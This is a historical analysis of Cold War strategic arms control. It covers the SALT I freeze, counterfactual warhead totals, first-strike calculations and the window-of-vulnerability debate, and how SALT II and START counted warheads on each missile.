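The Nixon administration argued that without a freeze the Soviet Union would have kept adding launchers, each of which could later have held a MIRVed missile. In the summer of 1972 officials projected another 1,000 Soviet ICBM launchers within five years and a fleet of more than 90 modern missile submarines. The ICBM figure matches five years of growth at the recent peak rate of about 200 launchers a year.

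William Van Cleave, the witness who had called the case for the agreement "promissory," disputed these numbers. He was a political scientist who had advised the American delegation on behalf of the Defense Department. In *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*, Van Cleave (1972) pointed out that the Pentagon's own reports had described Soviet silo construction as coming to a stop. The reports' submarine forecasts implied 66 to 69 modern boats by mid-1977, not many more than the 62 the agreement allowed.

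Van Cleave opposed the agreement and had a reason to play down its benefits, but the satellite evidence supports him on silos. American analysts counted 228 to 290 unfinished Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1969 and only about 90 by mid-1972.

Van Cleave's argument is weakened by the fact that American forecasts had usually been too low. In October 1968 the intelligence agencies put the Soviet goal for the next ten years at between 1,100 and 1,500 ICBM launchers, but the Soviet Union had 1,527 in operation less than four years later. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* acknowledges that analysts generally underestimated Soviet forces in the 1960s, especially several years ahead, because they failed to recognise how much the Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States. Van Cleave complained about the same errors in his testimony. If the forecasts he relied on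 were also too low, the freeze prevented more construction than he assumed.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on what the Soviet Union would have built without the agreement. In 1980 the average Soviet launcher carried 2.9 warheads. Seven more submarines with 16 tubes each would have added about 300 warheads at that average, and the Soviet Union might also have kept the 209 old single-warhead ICBMs it gave up under the agreement. If it had instead built everything the administration projected, it would have had about 4,400 more warheads than it did.

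The higher figure is based on the assumption that Soviet factories could have filled the new silos without delaying the conversion of old ones. Senator Henry Jackson suggested at the hearing that replacing the SS-9 and SS-11 could take up nearly all Soviet ICBM production capacity, and Van Cleave agreed. They may have underestimated that capacity. By the end of 1985 the Soviet Union had deployed 818 MIRVed ICBMs, an average of fewer than 80 a year since the end of 1974. Even allowing for the single-warhead missiles it also built and the greater complexity of the new ones, it could probably have produced missiles for some additional launchers.

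If the talks had ended, the United States would not have added launchers quickly, because it had none ready to build. It could have fitted MIRVs to its remaining 450 Minuteman IIs, adding nearly 1,000 warheads, but the agreement also allowed this.

### If the freeze had included a ban on MIRV tests

A test ban in early 1969 would have had by far the largest effect. With about one warhead on each launcher, the United States would have had some 1,700 missile warheads in 1980 and the Soviet Union some 2,400, together less than a third of the actual total. The Soviet Union might have fitted every SS-9 with the three-warhead payload it was already testing, but this would have added only about 600 warheads.

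By 1972 a ban on MIRV tests could no longer have restrained the United States, which had finished its main tests in 1970. It would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing MIRVs while the Americans deployed theirs, and Brezhnev refused a similar arrangement in 1973.

This alternative therefore depends on what Moscow would have accepted in 1969, which nobody knows, and on a change of mind in Washington. At a second hearing on 25 July 1972, printed in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973), Van Cleave said the American offer of 1970 was probably meant to set out a preferred result and to give Congress and the public a record that the government had tried. He did not think it had been a bargaining position.

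### If the agreement had limited warheads directly

The effect of a warhead ceiling would have depended on its level. The United States had about 4,000 missile warheads at the end of 1972 and planned to have about 7,000. A ceiling of 4,000 for each side would have cut the combined total for 1980 by more than 40 per cent. However, the United States would have had to abandon much of its programme, while the Soviet Union could still have doubled its force.

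A ceiling of 7,000 would have been easier for Washington to accept, but it would have prevented almost none of the buildup by 1980. The Soviet Union had 6,912 missile warheads at the end of that year. The limit would have begun to matter in 1981 and would have prevented about 3,000 Soviet warheads by 1989. Either ceiling would also have required a way to determine how many warheads each missile carried, which satellites could not do.

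The table compares these cases. Every row except the first is an estimate from the figures above, not a forecast made at the time.

| Case | American missile warheads, 1980 | Soviet missile warheads, 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 7,040 | 6,912 |
| No agreement, Soviet construction as forecast before the summit | 7,000–8,000 | about 7,400 |
| No agreement, Soviet construction as projected after the summit | 7,000–8,000 | about 11,300 |
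| Launcher freeze, with MIRV tests banned from early 1969 | about 1,700 | about 2,400 |
| Launcher freeze, with MIRV tests banned from 1972 | about 7,000 | about 2,400 |
| Equal ceiling of 4,000 warheads | 4,000 | up to 4,000 |
| Equal ceiling of 7,000 warheads | 7,000 | about 6,900 |

None of these cases covers bombers or cruise missiles, which either country could have expanded if an agreement had held down its missile warheads.

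### Whether the limits redirected the competition

According to the Office of the Historian's minutes, Gerard Smith warned at a July 1969 meeting that partial limits would divert the arms race into "permitted channels", and he mentioned the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a possible precedent. The treaty had prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and some observers thought the United States had tested more since then than before.

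Kissinger counted on a similar effect in 1972, because he thought the United States was ahead in technology. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, expected the freeze to slow Soviet technical progress too, because it would have to wait for more advanced equipment. Soviet engineers were flight-testing that equipment within a year, and the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes Foster's testimony as an example of misplaced optimism.

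If Jackson was right about production capacity, the freeze may have helped the Soviet buildup, because a ban on new silos left factories free to concentrate on replacing the missiles in existing ones. But American officials had expected that shift before the agreement. In February 1972 the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, reported that future Soviet progress would probably come from better missiles rather than more of them, and called this the Pentagon's greatest concern. Without Soviet records, it is hard to tell whether the freeze caused this change or Soviet planners had already chosen it.

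The evidence is clearer that the agreement increased American spending. Michael Krepon writes in *SALT's Rise and Fall* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012) that Laird and Admiral Moorer made their support conditional on money for Trident missile submarines, a new bomber and cruise missiles. He concludes that such programmes on both sides undid the agreement's limits. Kieninger also holds that the agreement forced the administration to put more resources into strategic weapons.

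These programmes explain little of the warhead growth of the 1970s. Of the three that Laird named in his testimony (Trident, the B-1 bomber and an ABM system called Site Defense), only Trident was still viable when the agreement expired in 1977, according to the Heritage Foundation. The first Trident submarine was not due until after that date. Trident also predated the bargain over ratification. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained to Kissinger about the new submarine programme in February 1972, saying a freeze would look like a device to stop Soviet construction while the Americans prepared to build. Laird's conditions probably protected Trident from budget cuts, but its warheads came later.

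### The ABM Treaty and the case for MIRVs

The main public argument for MIRVs had been that they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. When the Soviet Union proposed a separate ABM agreement in December 1970, some American officials and outside experts supported it. According to the University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*, they argued that strict limits on defences would relieve both countries of the pressure to add offensive weapons.

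The ABM Treaty allowed the Soviet Union 200 interceptors. Even with one warhead on each of its 1,710 missiles, the United States would have had more than eight warheads for each interceptor. The actual ratio of warheads to those 200 interceptors was 20 to 1 at the end of 1972 and 35 to 1 by 1980. The United States completed its planned deployment of Minuteman III and Poseidon without cutting it back in response to the treaty.

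Kissinger's office did not treat the treaty as a reason to stop. Its briefing notes list the MIRV programme among the things the agreements left untouched, and also present the limit on Soviet defences as critically important to the ability of American missiles to get through. American officials had other uses for the weapon. The Office of the Historian's rough notes of a June 1969 meeting have Nixon remarking that "first strike, counterforce can be an asset". (Counterforce means attacking the opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities.)

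Some officials also understood that the public argument for MIRVs depended on the Soviet Union keeping some defences. In July 1970 David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told Kissinger that MIRVs would be easier to defend before Congress if the Soviet Union had an ABM system around Moscow, according to Kieninger. A complete ban on ABMs would have removed even that justification. The chief Soviet delegate, Vladimir Semenov, explored a ban in July 1971, and Smith wanted to propose one at once, but Nixon refused.

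MIRVs still had some value as insurance, because either country could withdraw from the treaty and the Pentagon had testified that existing Soviet radars could support a thick defence of the Moscow region. But Van Cleave, who distrusted Soviet intentions, did not believe the Soviet Union could have deployed a nationwide system within five years even without an agreement. The United States would therefore have had some warning, which weakens the case for completing the whole MIRV programme as insurance.

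The treaty may have prevented a larger buildup. The United States never fitted MIRVs to its last 450 Minuteman IIs, and it did not add the 1,500 to 2,000 submarine warheads that Kissinger's office had described as possible. A growing Soviet defence would have strengthened the case for both.

### The ratification debate and Senator Jackson's demand

Objections to the unequal launcher totals began well before the signing. According to Arms Control Wonk, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, standing in for Moorer, wrote to Laird in July 1971 that the United States seemed likely to be "frozen in a position of serious strategic inferiority". In May 1972 Marshall Wright, a State Department official, warned the White House that it could not defend the agreement by saying that only the Soviet Union had been building. He predicted that most Americans would ask why their own country had not been building too.

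The two sides in the debate used different baselines. Administration witnesses compared the agreement with the forces they expected the Soviet Union to have in 1977 without it. Van Cleave compared it with 1969, when the two countries had about the same number of ICBM launchers and a freeze would have left the United States slightly ahead overall. He also argued that a formal vote for unequal numbers was worse than living with them, because other governments would take the vote as American acceptance of a weaker position.

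He told the committee that the Senate would undoubtedly consent and asked it to vote "Yes, but", on the condition that weapons programmes continued. Only two senators voted against each agreement.

Jackson's own condition was the amendment asking that a later treaty not leave the United States with lower levels of intercontinental strategic forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not specify launchers, but the 1972 agreement had counted launchers, and the difference in their number was the inequality people could see.

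Jackson and Van Cleave both expected the Soviet Union to concentrate on MIRVs and accuracy. They also cared about launchers, because they were concerned with how many weapons would survive a Soviet attack. Van Cleave pointed out that a Poseidon submarine with 160 warheads might be a single target for the Soviets.

But equal launcher totals would not have solved the problem they described. Raising the American ceiling to the Soviet level would have allowed the United States about 650 more launchers, which it had no plans to build, without removing any Soviet warheads. The demand for equality also made it harder to trade an advantage in one kind of weapon for an advantage in another. In March 1974 Kissinger offered to let the Soviet Union keep more launchers in return for an American lead in MIRVed missiles. Such a treaty would have been hard to reconcile with Jackson's amendment, but the offer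 failed earlier, when Brezhnev rejected it and insisted on equal MIRV limits.

Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal totals at Vladivostok that November. Their joint statement, in the Ford Library's files, provides for one limit on strategic delivery vehicles and another on missiles equipped with MIRVs, but none on the number of warheads each of those missiles could carry.

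## What more warheads per missile did to first-strike calculations

When every missile carried one warhead, attacking an equally large missile force made little sense, because the attacker had to use at least one missile for each one it destroyed. A missile with MIRVs could threaten several silos. From the mid-1970s, many American officials and analysts feared that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy nearly all American ICBMs with a small part of its own force.

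### Why silo-based MIRVs worried both sides

Albert Wohlstetter had argued in the 1950s, in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, that a country deters an attack by being able to strike back after it. On this view, only the weapons that would survive an attack count toward deterrence. MIRVs gave an attacker more warheads to aim at each silo and put more of the defender's warheads inside each silo. Both sides would know that, in a crisis, the owner of such missiles might feel pressure to fire them before losing them.

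Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first. Nitze wrote in *The Strategic Balance Between Hope and Skepticism* that the American SALT delegation wanted limits that would help maintain it. Kissinger wrote in Time in 1983 that the rough balance of missiles and bombers under SALT I had made a surprise attack much less likely, but that multiple warheads were bound to restore the attacker's advantage, even between equal forces.

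In a 1965 draft memo to President Johnson, the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces*, Robert McNamara warned that accurate Soviet MIRVs combined with a reasonably good ABM system could threaten the American ability to retaliate. He thought this unlikely, but technically possible for the Soviets over the next ten years. In the same memo, he recommended buying the Minuteman III.

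The Soviet Union had more to lose from an attack on silos. At the end of 1985 its ICBMs carried nearly two-thirds of its strategic weapons, while American ICBMs carried less than a fifth of the American total. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, satellite photographs convinced the Soviet high command that American ICBMs were first-strike weapons, because their silos looked poorly protected and stood close together.

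### One warhead against one silo

Whether a warhead destroys a silo depends mainly on two distances. The lethal radius is the distance within which the explosion is strong enough to wreck the silo. The circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads fall. If the misses scatter evenly in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is:

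P = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the exponent is 1 and the chance of destroying the silo is 50 per cent, as the definition of CEP requires. The formula assumes that the warhead arrives and explodes, and that it destroys the silo if and only if it explodes within the lethal radius.

*The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, Scientific American, 1983) works through the case that most alarmed American planners, a Soviet attack on Minuteman silos. It assumes a silo can withstand a blast pressure of 2,000 pounds per square inch, which a half-megaton warhead produces out to about 300 metres. American estimates gave the best Soviet missiles a CEP of 250 metres. The silo's chance of surviving one warhead is therefore 0.5 raised to the power (300 ÷ 250)², or 1.44, which gives a 63 per cent chance of destroying it.

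Accuracy matters more than yield because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Doubling the yield multiplies the exponent by about 1.6, which in this example would raise the chance of destroying a silo from 63 to 79 per cent. Halving the CEP multiplies the exponent by four and would raise the chance to 98 per cent. Designers who halved the CEP could cut the yield to an eighth and keep the same chance of destroying a silo. Better guidance could therefore remove the counterforce handicap of dividing a missile's payload among smaller warheads.

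### A worked exchange

Suppose a country attacks 1,000 silos with two warheads each, and each warhead has a 56 per cent chance of success. (The lethal radius would have to be about 9 per cent larger than the CEP.) A silo survives only if both warheads fail:

0.44 × 0.44 = 0.1936, or about 194 surviving silos out of 1,000

The attack takes 2,000 warheads. The attacker would need 2,000 launchers if each missile carried one warhead, more than the United States had on land and at sea combined, but 200 if each carried ten.

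The table shows what happens when both sides have 1,000 missiles in silos and one of them strikes first at these odds.

| Warheads on every missile | Missiles the attacker fires | Silos destroyed | Attacker's unused warheads | Defender's surviving warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 (one warhead per silo) | 560 | 0 | 440 |
| 3 | 667 (two per silo) | 806 | about 1,000 | about 580 |
| 10 | 200 (two per silo) | 806 | 8,000 | about 1,940 |

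With one warhead per missile, the attacker disarms itself and leaves the defender with 440 missiles. With ten, it ends up with four times as many warheads as the defender. Every row has the same number of launchers, so the three cases would be identical under a treaty that counted only launchers.

Multiplying 0.44 by 0.44 assumes that the two warheads fail independently, so that the first one's failure doesn't change the second one's chance of failing. Planners can remove one shared cause of failure by taking the two warheads from different missiles, but they can do little about others, such as a silo that is stronger than they believed. If both warheads always succeeded or failed together, the second would add nothing, and 440 silos would survive instead of 194.

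The 1,000 American Minuteman silos held about 2,100 warheads, so a Soviet attack that aimed two warheads at each silo could at best have destroyed slightly more warheads than it used. The 308 Soviet SS-18 silos held up to 3,080 warheads, and an American attack on the same basis would have used only 616. By this measure the Soviet force was the more attractive target, but the United States did not yet have missiles good enough to exploit this. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978), the Minuteman force could have destroyed no more than about 40 to 60 per cent of Soviet ICBMs, even in a first strike.

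### Nitze and the window of vulnerability

Paul Nitze, by then out of government, made the best-known case for alarm in the January 1976 issue of Foreign Affairs. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of his biography, sets out the sequence he feared. The Soviet Union destroys the American ICBMs while limiting civilian deaths. The president can still use submarines and bombers against Soviet cities, but their inhabitants have already left or taken shelter. The Soviet Union has also kept enough missiles to destroy American cities in reply, so the president gives in.

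The chapter calls the chance of a president surrendering extremely slim. Nitze worried that Soviet leaders, emboldened by the mere possibility, might take greater risks around the world, expecting the United States to back down in a crisis as the Soviet Union had over Cuba in 1962. He proposed protecting the American missiles by building many cheap shelters and moving a smaller number of missiles among them at random.

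The argument became known as the "window of vulnerability". The window was the period from the early 1980s, when Soviet missiles would be able to destroy American silos, until new American missiles arrived later in the decade. In one common version, the Soviet Union could destroy about 90 per cent of American ICBMs with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. At ten warheads each, those 210 missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, or two for each American silo.

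Official estimates became more pessimistic as analysts credited Soviet missiles with greater accuracy.

| Estimate | Conditions or date of the attack | American ICBMs or silos destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office, 1978 | CEP of 1,200 to 1,500 feet (370 to 460 metres) | 40 to 60 per cent |
| Congressional Budget Office, 1978 | CEP of 600 feet (180 metres), mid-to-late 1980s | Over 90 per cent |
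| Intelligence agencies, 1978 | 1988 | About 98 per cent |
| Intelligence agencies, 1981 | 1981 | 75 to 80 per cent |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, about 1983 | Current forces | 70 to 75 per cent |

Even if these figures were right, the ability to destroy silos was not enough for a successful first strike. The Congressional Budget Office pointed out that submarines carried about half of American warheads and bombers carried about half of the force's area-destroying power. Submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive, so the United States could still devastate the Soviet Union.

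Nitze's argument allowed for American weapons surviving a first strike, but assumed the president would be unwilling to use them because attacking Soviet cities would bring the destruction of American ones. Its weak point is the assumption that cities would be the only targets left. The Congressional Budget Office judged that, even after losing every ICBM, the United States would have enough weapons to attack Soviet conventional forces or isolated economic targets, in addition to those it needed for cities. The president would have had choices other than surrender and mutual destruction, although none would have promptly destroyed the remaining Soviet missiles.

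Others challenged Nitze's premises. In July 1976 he told Jimmy Carter, then a presidential candidate, that by the mid-1980s American retaliation might kill only 4.5 per cent of the Soviet population. Cyrus Vance and Harold Brown, who became Carter's secretaries of state and defence, replied that this was a worst case based on doubtful assumptions about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* notes that the window thesis was exclusively Western and that no Soviet authority could be cited for it. This is weak evidence about Soviet plans, which Soviet officials would hardly have advertised, but it matters because Nitze's scenario required Soviet leaders to believe they had an advantage.

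### Timing, reliability and fratricide

John Steinbruner and Thomas Garwin criticised the simple calculations in their 1976 article *Strategic Vulnerability*. They stressed that an attacker would have to time thousands of warheads precisely, that some missiles would fail, and that the first explosions could disable warheads arriving later, an effect analysts call fratricide.

Bunn and Tsipis quantified similar objections seven years later. If every missile worked, aiming two warheads at each silo, each with a 63 per cent chance of destroying it, would destroy 86 per cent of the silos. They thought 75 per cent reliability more plausible for Soviet missiles, which lowered the result to 72 per cent, close to the Joint Chiefs' figure. They then changed one assumption at a time.

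| Change from the 72 per cent case | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| CEP 10 per cent larger than expected | 66 per cent |
| Explosive effect 25 per cent weaker | 66 per cent |
| Reliability 10 per cent lower | 67 per cent |
| Silos 20 per cent harder | 68 per cent |
| Modest fratricide | 65 per cent |
| Modest fratricide, with some missiles escaping between waves | 56 per cent |
| All the unfavourable variations together | 45 per cent |

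Nobody could have tested most of these assumptions. No silo had been exposed to a nuclear explosion, and the Soviet Union fired most of its test missiles a distance of 6,500 kilometres, but many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. An error in the map position of a missile field or in the model of the Earth's gravity would shift many warheads in the same direction, so firing more of them would not average it out.

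Fratricide made timing especially difficult. If two warheads arrived at a silo together, radiation from the first explosion would destroy the second. If the second came a few seconds later, it would meet the fireball, violent winds and debris. A reentry vehicle passes through the cloud at about six kilometres a second, and at that speed a particle weighing a few grams would probably destroy it. The larger particles can take 20 minutes to fall. But if the attacker waited that long, surviving American missiles could launch in the meantime, since they rise slowly enough for the dust to do them little harm.

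The attacker could respond by exploding further warheads over the silo fields at intervals to destroy missiles as they rose, a tactic called pindown, though this would use up more weapons. It could also send a third warhead to each silo. In the worst case Bunn and Tsipis considered, the third warhead would have raised the share of silos destroyed from 45 to 57 per cent, using 1,000 more Soviet warheads to destroy about 250 American ones.

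These uncertainties do not prove that an attack would have failed, since missiles might also have performed better than expected. But a cautious American planner assumed that Soviet missiles would work well, while a cautious Soviet planner had to assume that they would not. American estimates could therefore be a reasonable basis for protecting silos and still be a poor guide to what Soviet leaders would dare to attempt.

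### What the Soviet records show

Soviet documents that became available after the Cold War suggest that the American estimates of accuracy were also wrong. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. These papers include flight-test results and technical data.

In the mid-1970s American intelligence estimated the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVed missiles at about 470 metres. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts known as Team B, including Nitze, reassess the evidence. Later official estimates were about 400 metres. After the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 in October 1977, American analysts estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. The Soviet records list 650 to 700 metres for the first versions and 350 to 430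 for the improved ones.

The table below applies the formula to an attack on 1,000 silos, assuming a constant lethal radius of 300 metres and two independent, perfectly reliable warheads for each silo.

| CEP | Where the figure comes from | Chance per warhead | Surviving silos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 metres | American estimate, more accurate end | 72 per cent | about 80 |
| 280 metres | American estimate, less accurate end | 55 per cent | about 200 |
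| 400 metres | Soviet records, improved missiles | 32 per cent | about 460 |
| 700 metres | Soviet records, first SS-17 and SS-18 | 12 per cent | about 780 |

Podvig assumed slightly softer silos and 85 per cent reliability, and calculated that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier. He ignored fratricide, and including it would have lowered the result further. But he also notes, citing Steinbruner and Garwin, that simple models of this kind tend to understate what an attacker can do.

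Podvig concludes that the Soviet Union never had the ability to destroy most of the Minuteman force. That seems slightly too strong, because the American estimate for 1981 was that it could destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the force, and his own model gives a figure close to that for 1991. It is safer to say that the threat arrived about a decade later than the Americans had estimated. More accurate Soviet missiles, with a CEP of about 220 metres, entered service in 1988. American analysts had begun to correct their overestimate of Soviet accuracy before the archives opened, revising the SS-19's CEP in 1985 from about 220 metres to about 390.

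Podvig infers from the records that the main Soviet aim was to be able to retaliate. Soviet planners spent heavily on missiles that could be launched after a nuclear attack, on mobile launchers and on early-warning systems. That evidence is not decisive, because protecting its own missiles would also help a country that meant to strike first and then absorb the reply. The planners expected to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and no growth after that, while American forecasters expected about 10,000 by 1988. The Soviets also tested a warhead that could steer itself to its target, which would have greatly improved accuracy, but shelved it in 1980. This is stronger evidence than the spending, because a country preparing to destroy silos would have badly wanted such a warhead.

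The fear had large effects even without the capability. It helped justify two accurate new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident II, which would in turn threaten Soviet silos. The Congressional Budget Office had warned in 1978 that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell an American force meant for retaliation from one meant for a first strike. In a serious crisis, they might then attack to avoid losing their missiles.

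### The Scowcroft Commission

By 1983 the United States had spent years looking for a way to base the MX that would survive an attack. President Ronald Reagan gave the problem to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general. In its report of 6 April, the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) accepted the pessimistic estimates and said that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American ICBM silos. But it said this did not require an urgent remedy, because an attacker could not consider the silos separately from the bombers.

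The commission based its reasoning on flight times. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases much sooner than ICBMs could reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched everything at once, the bomber bases would be hit more than a quarter of an hour before the silos, and the president could launch the ICBMs in that interval. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, the alert bombers would take off as soon as the first Soviet ICBMs rose. Either way, a large part of the American force would escape. The only exception was an attack on the silos that spared the bomber bases, and for that the commission relied on the surviving forces and the attacker's uncertainties.

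The commission recommended putting 100 MX missiles, with ten warheads each, into existing Minuteman silos. It argued that the United States needed to threaten Soviet military targets and that cancelling the missile would remove a Soviet incentive to negotiate. It also said 100 missiles would be too few to attack all Soviet silos.

This proposal was awkward because it put more warheads into silos that the commission itself considered vulnerable. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that 200 Soviet warheads could destroy about 770 of the 1,000 MX warheads, even with fratricide and other unfavourable conditions. In *Leaning on Scowcroft: The Politics of Saving the MX*, Miller called the report "a shrewdly crafted political package". He observed that only the bargaining argument allowed the commission to praise single-warhead missiles while recommending one with ten. Reagan endorsed the recommendations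 on 19 April (Reagan Library, 1983).

### Single-warhead missiles

For the longer term, the commission wanted a small, single-warhead ICBM weighing about 15 tons, compared with nearly 100 for the MX. An attacker would have to use at least one warhead to destroy each missile, so an attack could not improve its position. A small missile could also travel on a hardened vehicle, which would force the attacker to bombard large areas. The Congressional Budget Office later estimated that close to half of a planned force of 500 such missiles would survive the Soviet attack it anticipated under SALT-type limits.

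Kissinger, who advised the commission, made a similar proposal in his 1983 Time essay. The United States would deploy no more land-based missiles with MIRVs after about 1990 and would gradually replace those it had with single-warhead missiles, most of them mobile. The number of new missiles would depend on how many warheads the Soviet Union kept. Kissinger wanted to make these changes even if Moscow refused to join, because more American launchers would give Soviet planners more targets without making an American surprise attack any easier.

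His plan for verification relied on flight tests. A treaty would allow only missile types that a country had tested with a single warhead and never with MIRVs. Mobile launchers would be harder to count than silos, so he wanted a limit high enough that a country would have to cheat on a scale the other side would notice to exceed it.

Limits on launchers worked against the remedy of spreading warheads over single-warhead missiles. The commission explained that the limits had encouraged both countries to build large missiles and fit as many warheads as possible on each. Cost added to this incentive, since a few large missiles are cheaper than many small ones. Putting the 2,100 Minuteman warheads on single-warhead missiles would have taken 2,100 launchers, about twice as many as the United States had for ICBMs in 1972. Nitze had written to Carter in March 1977 that cutting launchers without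 cutting Soviet throw-weight would increase the danger of nuclear war, because it would leave fewer targets for the same warheads. The commission agreed that such cuts could be destabilising and recommended that future treaties set equal limits on warheads of roughly similar yield. A decade later, the United States and Russia agreed in the START II treaty to give up all land-based missiles with MIRVs.

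## How later treaties counted warheads

Satellites still could not photograph the inside of a silo after 1972, so the negotiators of later treaties had to base warhead counts on something the other side could observe. SALT II used a missile's flight tests. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, and New START relied on declarations that inspectors could check.

### SALT II and the test record

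At Vladivostok in November 1974, Ford and Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, with MIRVs on no more than 1,320 of them. They did not settle how to tell which launchers had MIRVs. The Soviets reportedly offered to display MIRV-handling equipment beside some SS-18 silos, but this would have identified only the missiles they chose to declare.

President Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Once a country had flight-tested a missile type with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, the treaty counted every missile of that type as MIRVed, even those carrying a single warhead. Similarly, if one launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRV launchers, except those for testing and training. The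 treaty therefore used flight tests, which outsiders could observe, to classify missiles that were later hidden in silos.

SALT II's overall ceiling was to fall from 2,400 to 2,250 in 1981. Within it, each side could have a combined total of 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. No more than 1,200 of these could be missile launchers, and no more than 820 could be launchers for MIRVed ICBMs.

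The type rule overcounted MIRVed launchers, because each single-warhead SS-17, SS-18 or SS-19 counted toward the MIRV ceilings. But American analysts no longer had to work out which version was in which silo.

The rule worked less well where different missiles were in similar silos. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile areas in Ukraine, the Soviet Union had both single-warhead SS-11s and MIRVed SS-19s, in silos that looked much alike from above. The two governments agreed to count every ICBM launcher in both areas as MIRVed. For future conversions, SALT II required visible design differences between launchers with MIRVs and launchers without them, but it exempted conversion programmes already under way.

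SALT II also capped the warheads on each existing type of ICBM at the largest number its owner had tested by 1 May 1979. The caps were four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18, which matched what those missiles carried. The cap was looser for the American Minuteman III, which had been tested with seven warheads but carried three, though the United States promised not to exceed three. Submarine missiles of any type could carry up to 14 warheads, the number the US Navy had tested on Poseidon, so the Navy could have added warheads to its Poseidons.

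The negotiators tried to close several loopholes in the caps. During a test, a missile's bus could not make more release manoeuvres than the permitted number of warheads, even if it released nothing, because the extra manoeuvres would show that it could release more. New reentry vehicles on existing ICBMs could not be lighter than the lightest already tested on that type, which prevented designers from making room for more. If a single-warhead ICBM had a device for aiming its warhead, the reentry vehicle had to weigh at least half the throw-weight, so the missile could not have a large empty space for others. SALT II also settled the old argument over silo size by allowing a 32 per cent increase in volume.

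Together, the ceilings and caps implied a limit on warheads that appears nowhere in the text. With 308 SS-18s and 512 SS-19s, the Soviet Union would have filled its allowance of 820 MIRVed ICBMs:

(308 × 10) + (512 × 6) = 6,152 warheads

The limit was somewhat soft, because each side could also introduce one new type of light ICBM with up to ten warheads.

SALT II never entered into force. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Each government still said it would observe the terms as long as the other did. Ronald Reagan abandoned that policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations. At the end of 1985 the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBMs, two below the ceiling, which is good evidence that it took this limit seriously, whether or not it complied with others.

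### START I and its assigned numbers

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, was the first to set a ceiling on warheads. It allowed each side 6,000, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. The two governments assigned each missile type a warhead count, such as ten for the SS-18, six for the SS-19, three for the Minuteman III and eight for the submarine-launched Trident II. Multiplying the number of deployed missiles of each type by that type's count and adding the results gave a country's total.

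Under START I, the two sides still counted launchers and multiplied by an assigned number of warheads per missile, but that number was now easier to check. SALT II had banned encrypting telemetry only where it would impede verification. START I required both sides, with a few exceptions, to broadcast telemetry from missile tests without encryption and to hand over recordings afterwards. Each side could then check whether a missile had released more warheads in a test than its assigned number.

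START I also allowed the inspections that Moscow had refused in 1970. Inspectors could visit a missile or submarine base at short notice and choose a missile. The host then exposed the missile's front end, keeping the reentry vehicles covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. They only had to confirm that the missile carried no more warheads than the number assigned to it.

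A country that put fewer warheads on a missile than the number declared for its type usually got no credit. START I allowed "downloading" within strict limits, letting a country remove warheads from a missile type and declare a lower number for it. A country that removed more than two warheads per missile generally had to destroy the platform that had held them and fit a smaller one. The Soviet SS-N-18 went from seven warheads to three under these provisions, which is probably why Norris and Cochran lowered their figure for it.

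The bomber rules were deliberately generous. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs and short-range missiles it could carry. An American bomber with cruise missiles usually counted as ten, although it could carry 20.

By the time START I expired, its warhead totals were far above the numbers actually deployed. The last data exchange, from July 2009, attributed 5,916 warheads to the United States and 3,897 to Russia. Independent estimates for that year were about 2,200 American and 2,800 Russian warheads on operational missiles and bombers. The difference was larger for the United States because it had removed many warheads from its missiles, and because launchers and bombers it no longer used still counted until it dismantled or converted them under the treaty's procedures.

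### START II and the ban that never took effect

START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 warheads and banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. The ban would have removed the most tempting targets and made ICBMs easy to count, since each launcher would again have held only one warhead.

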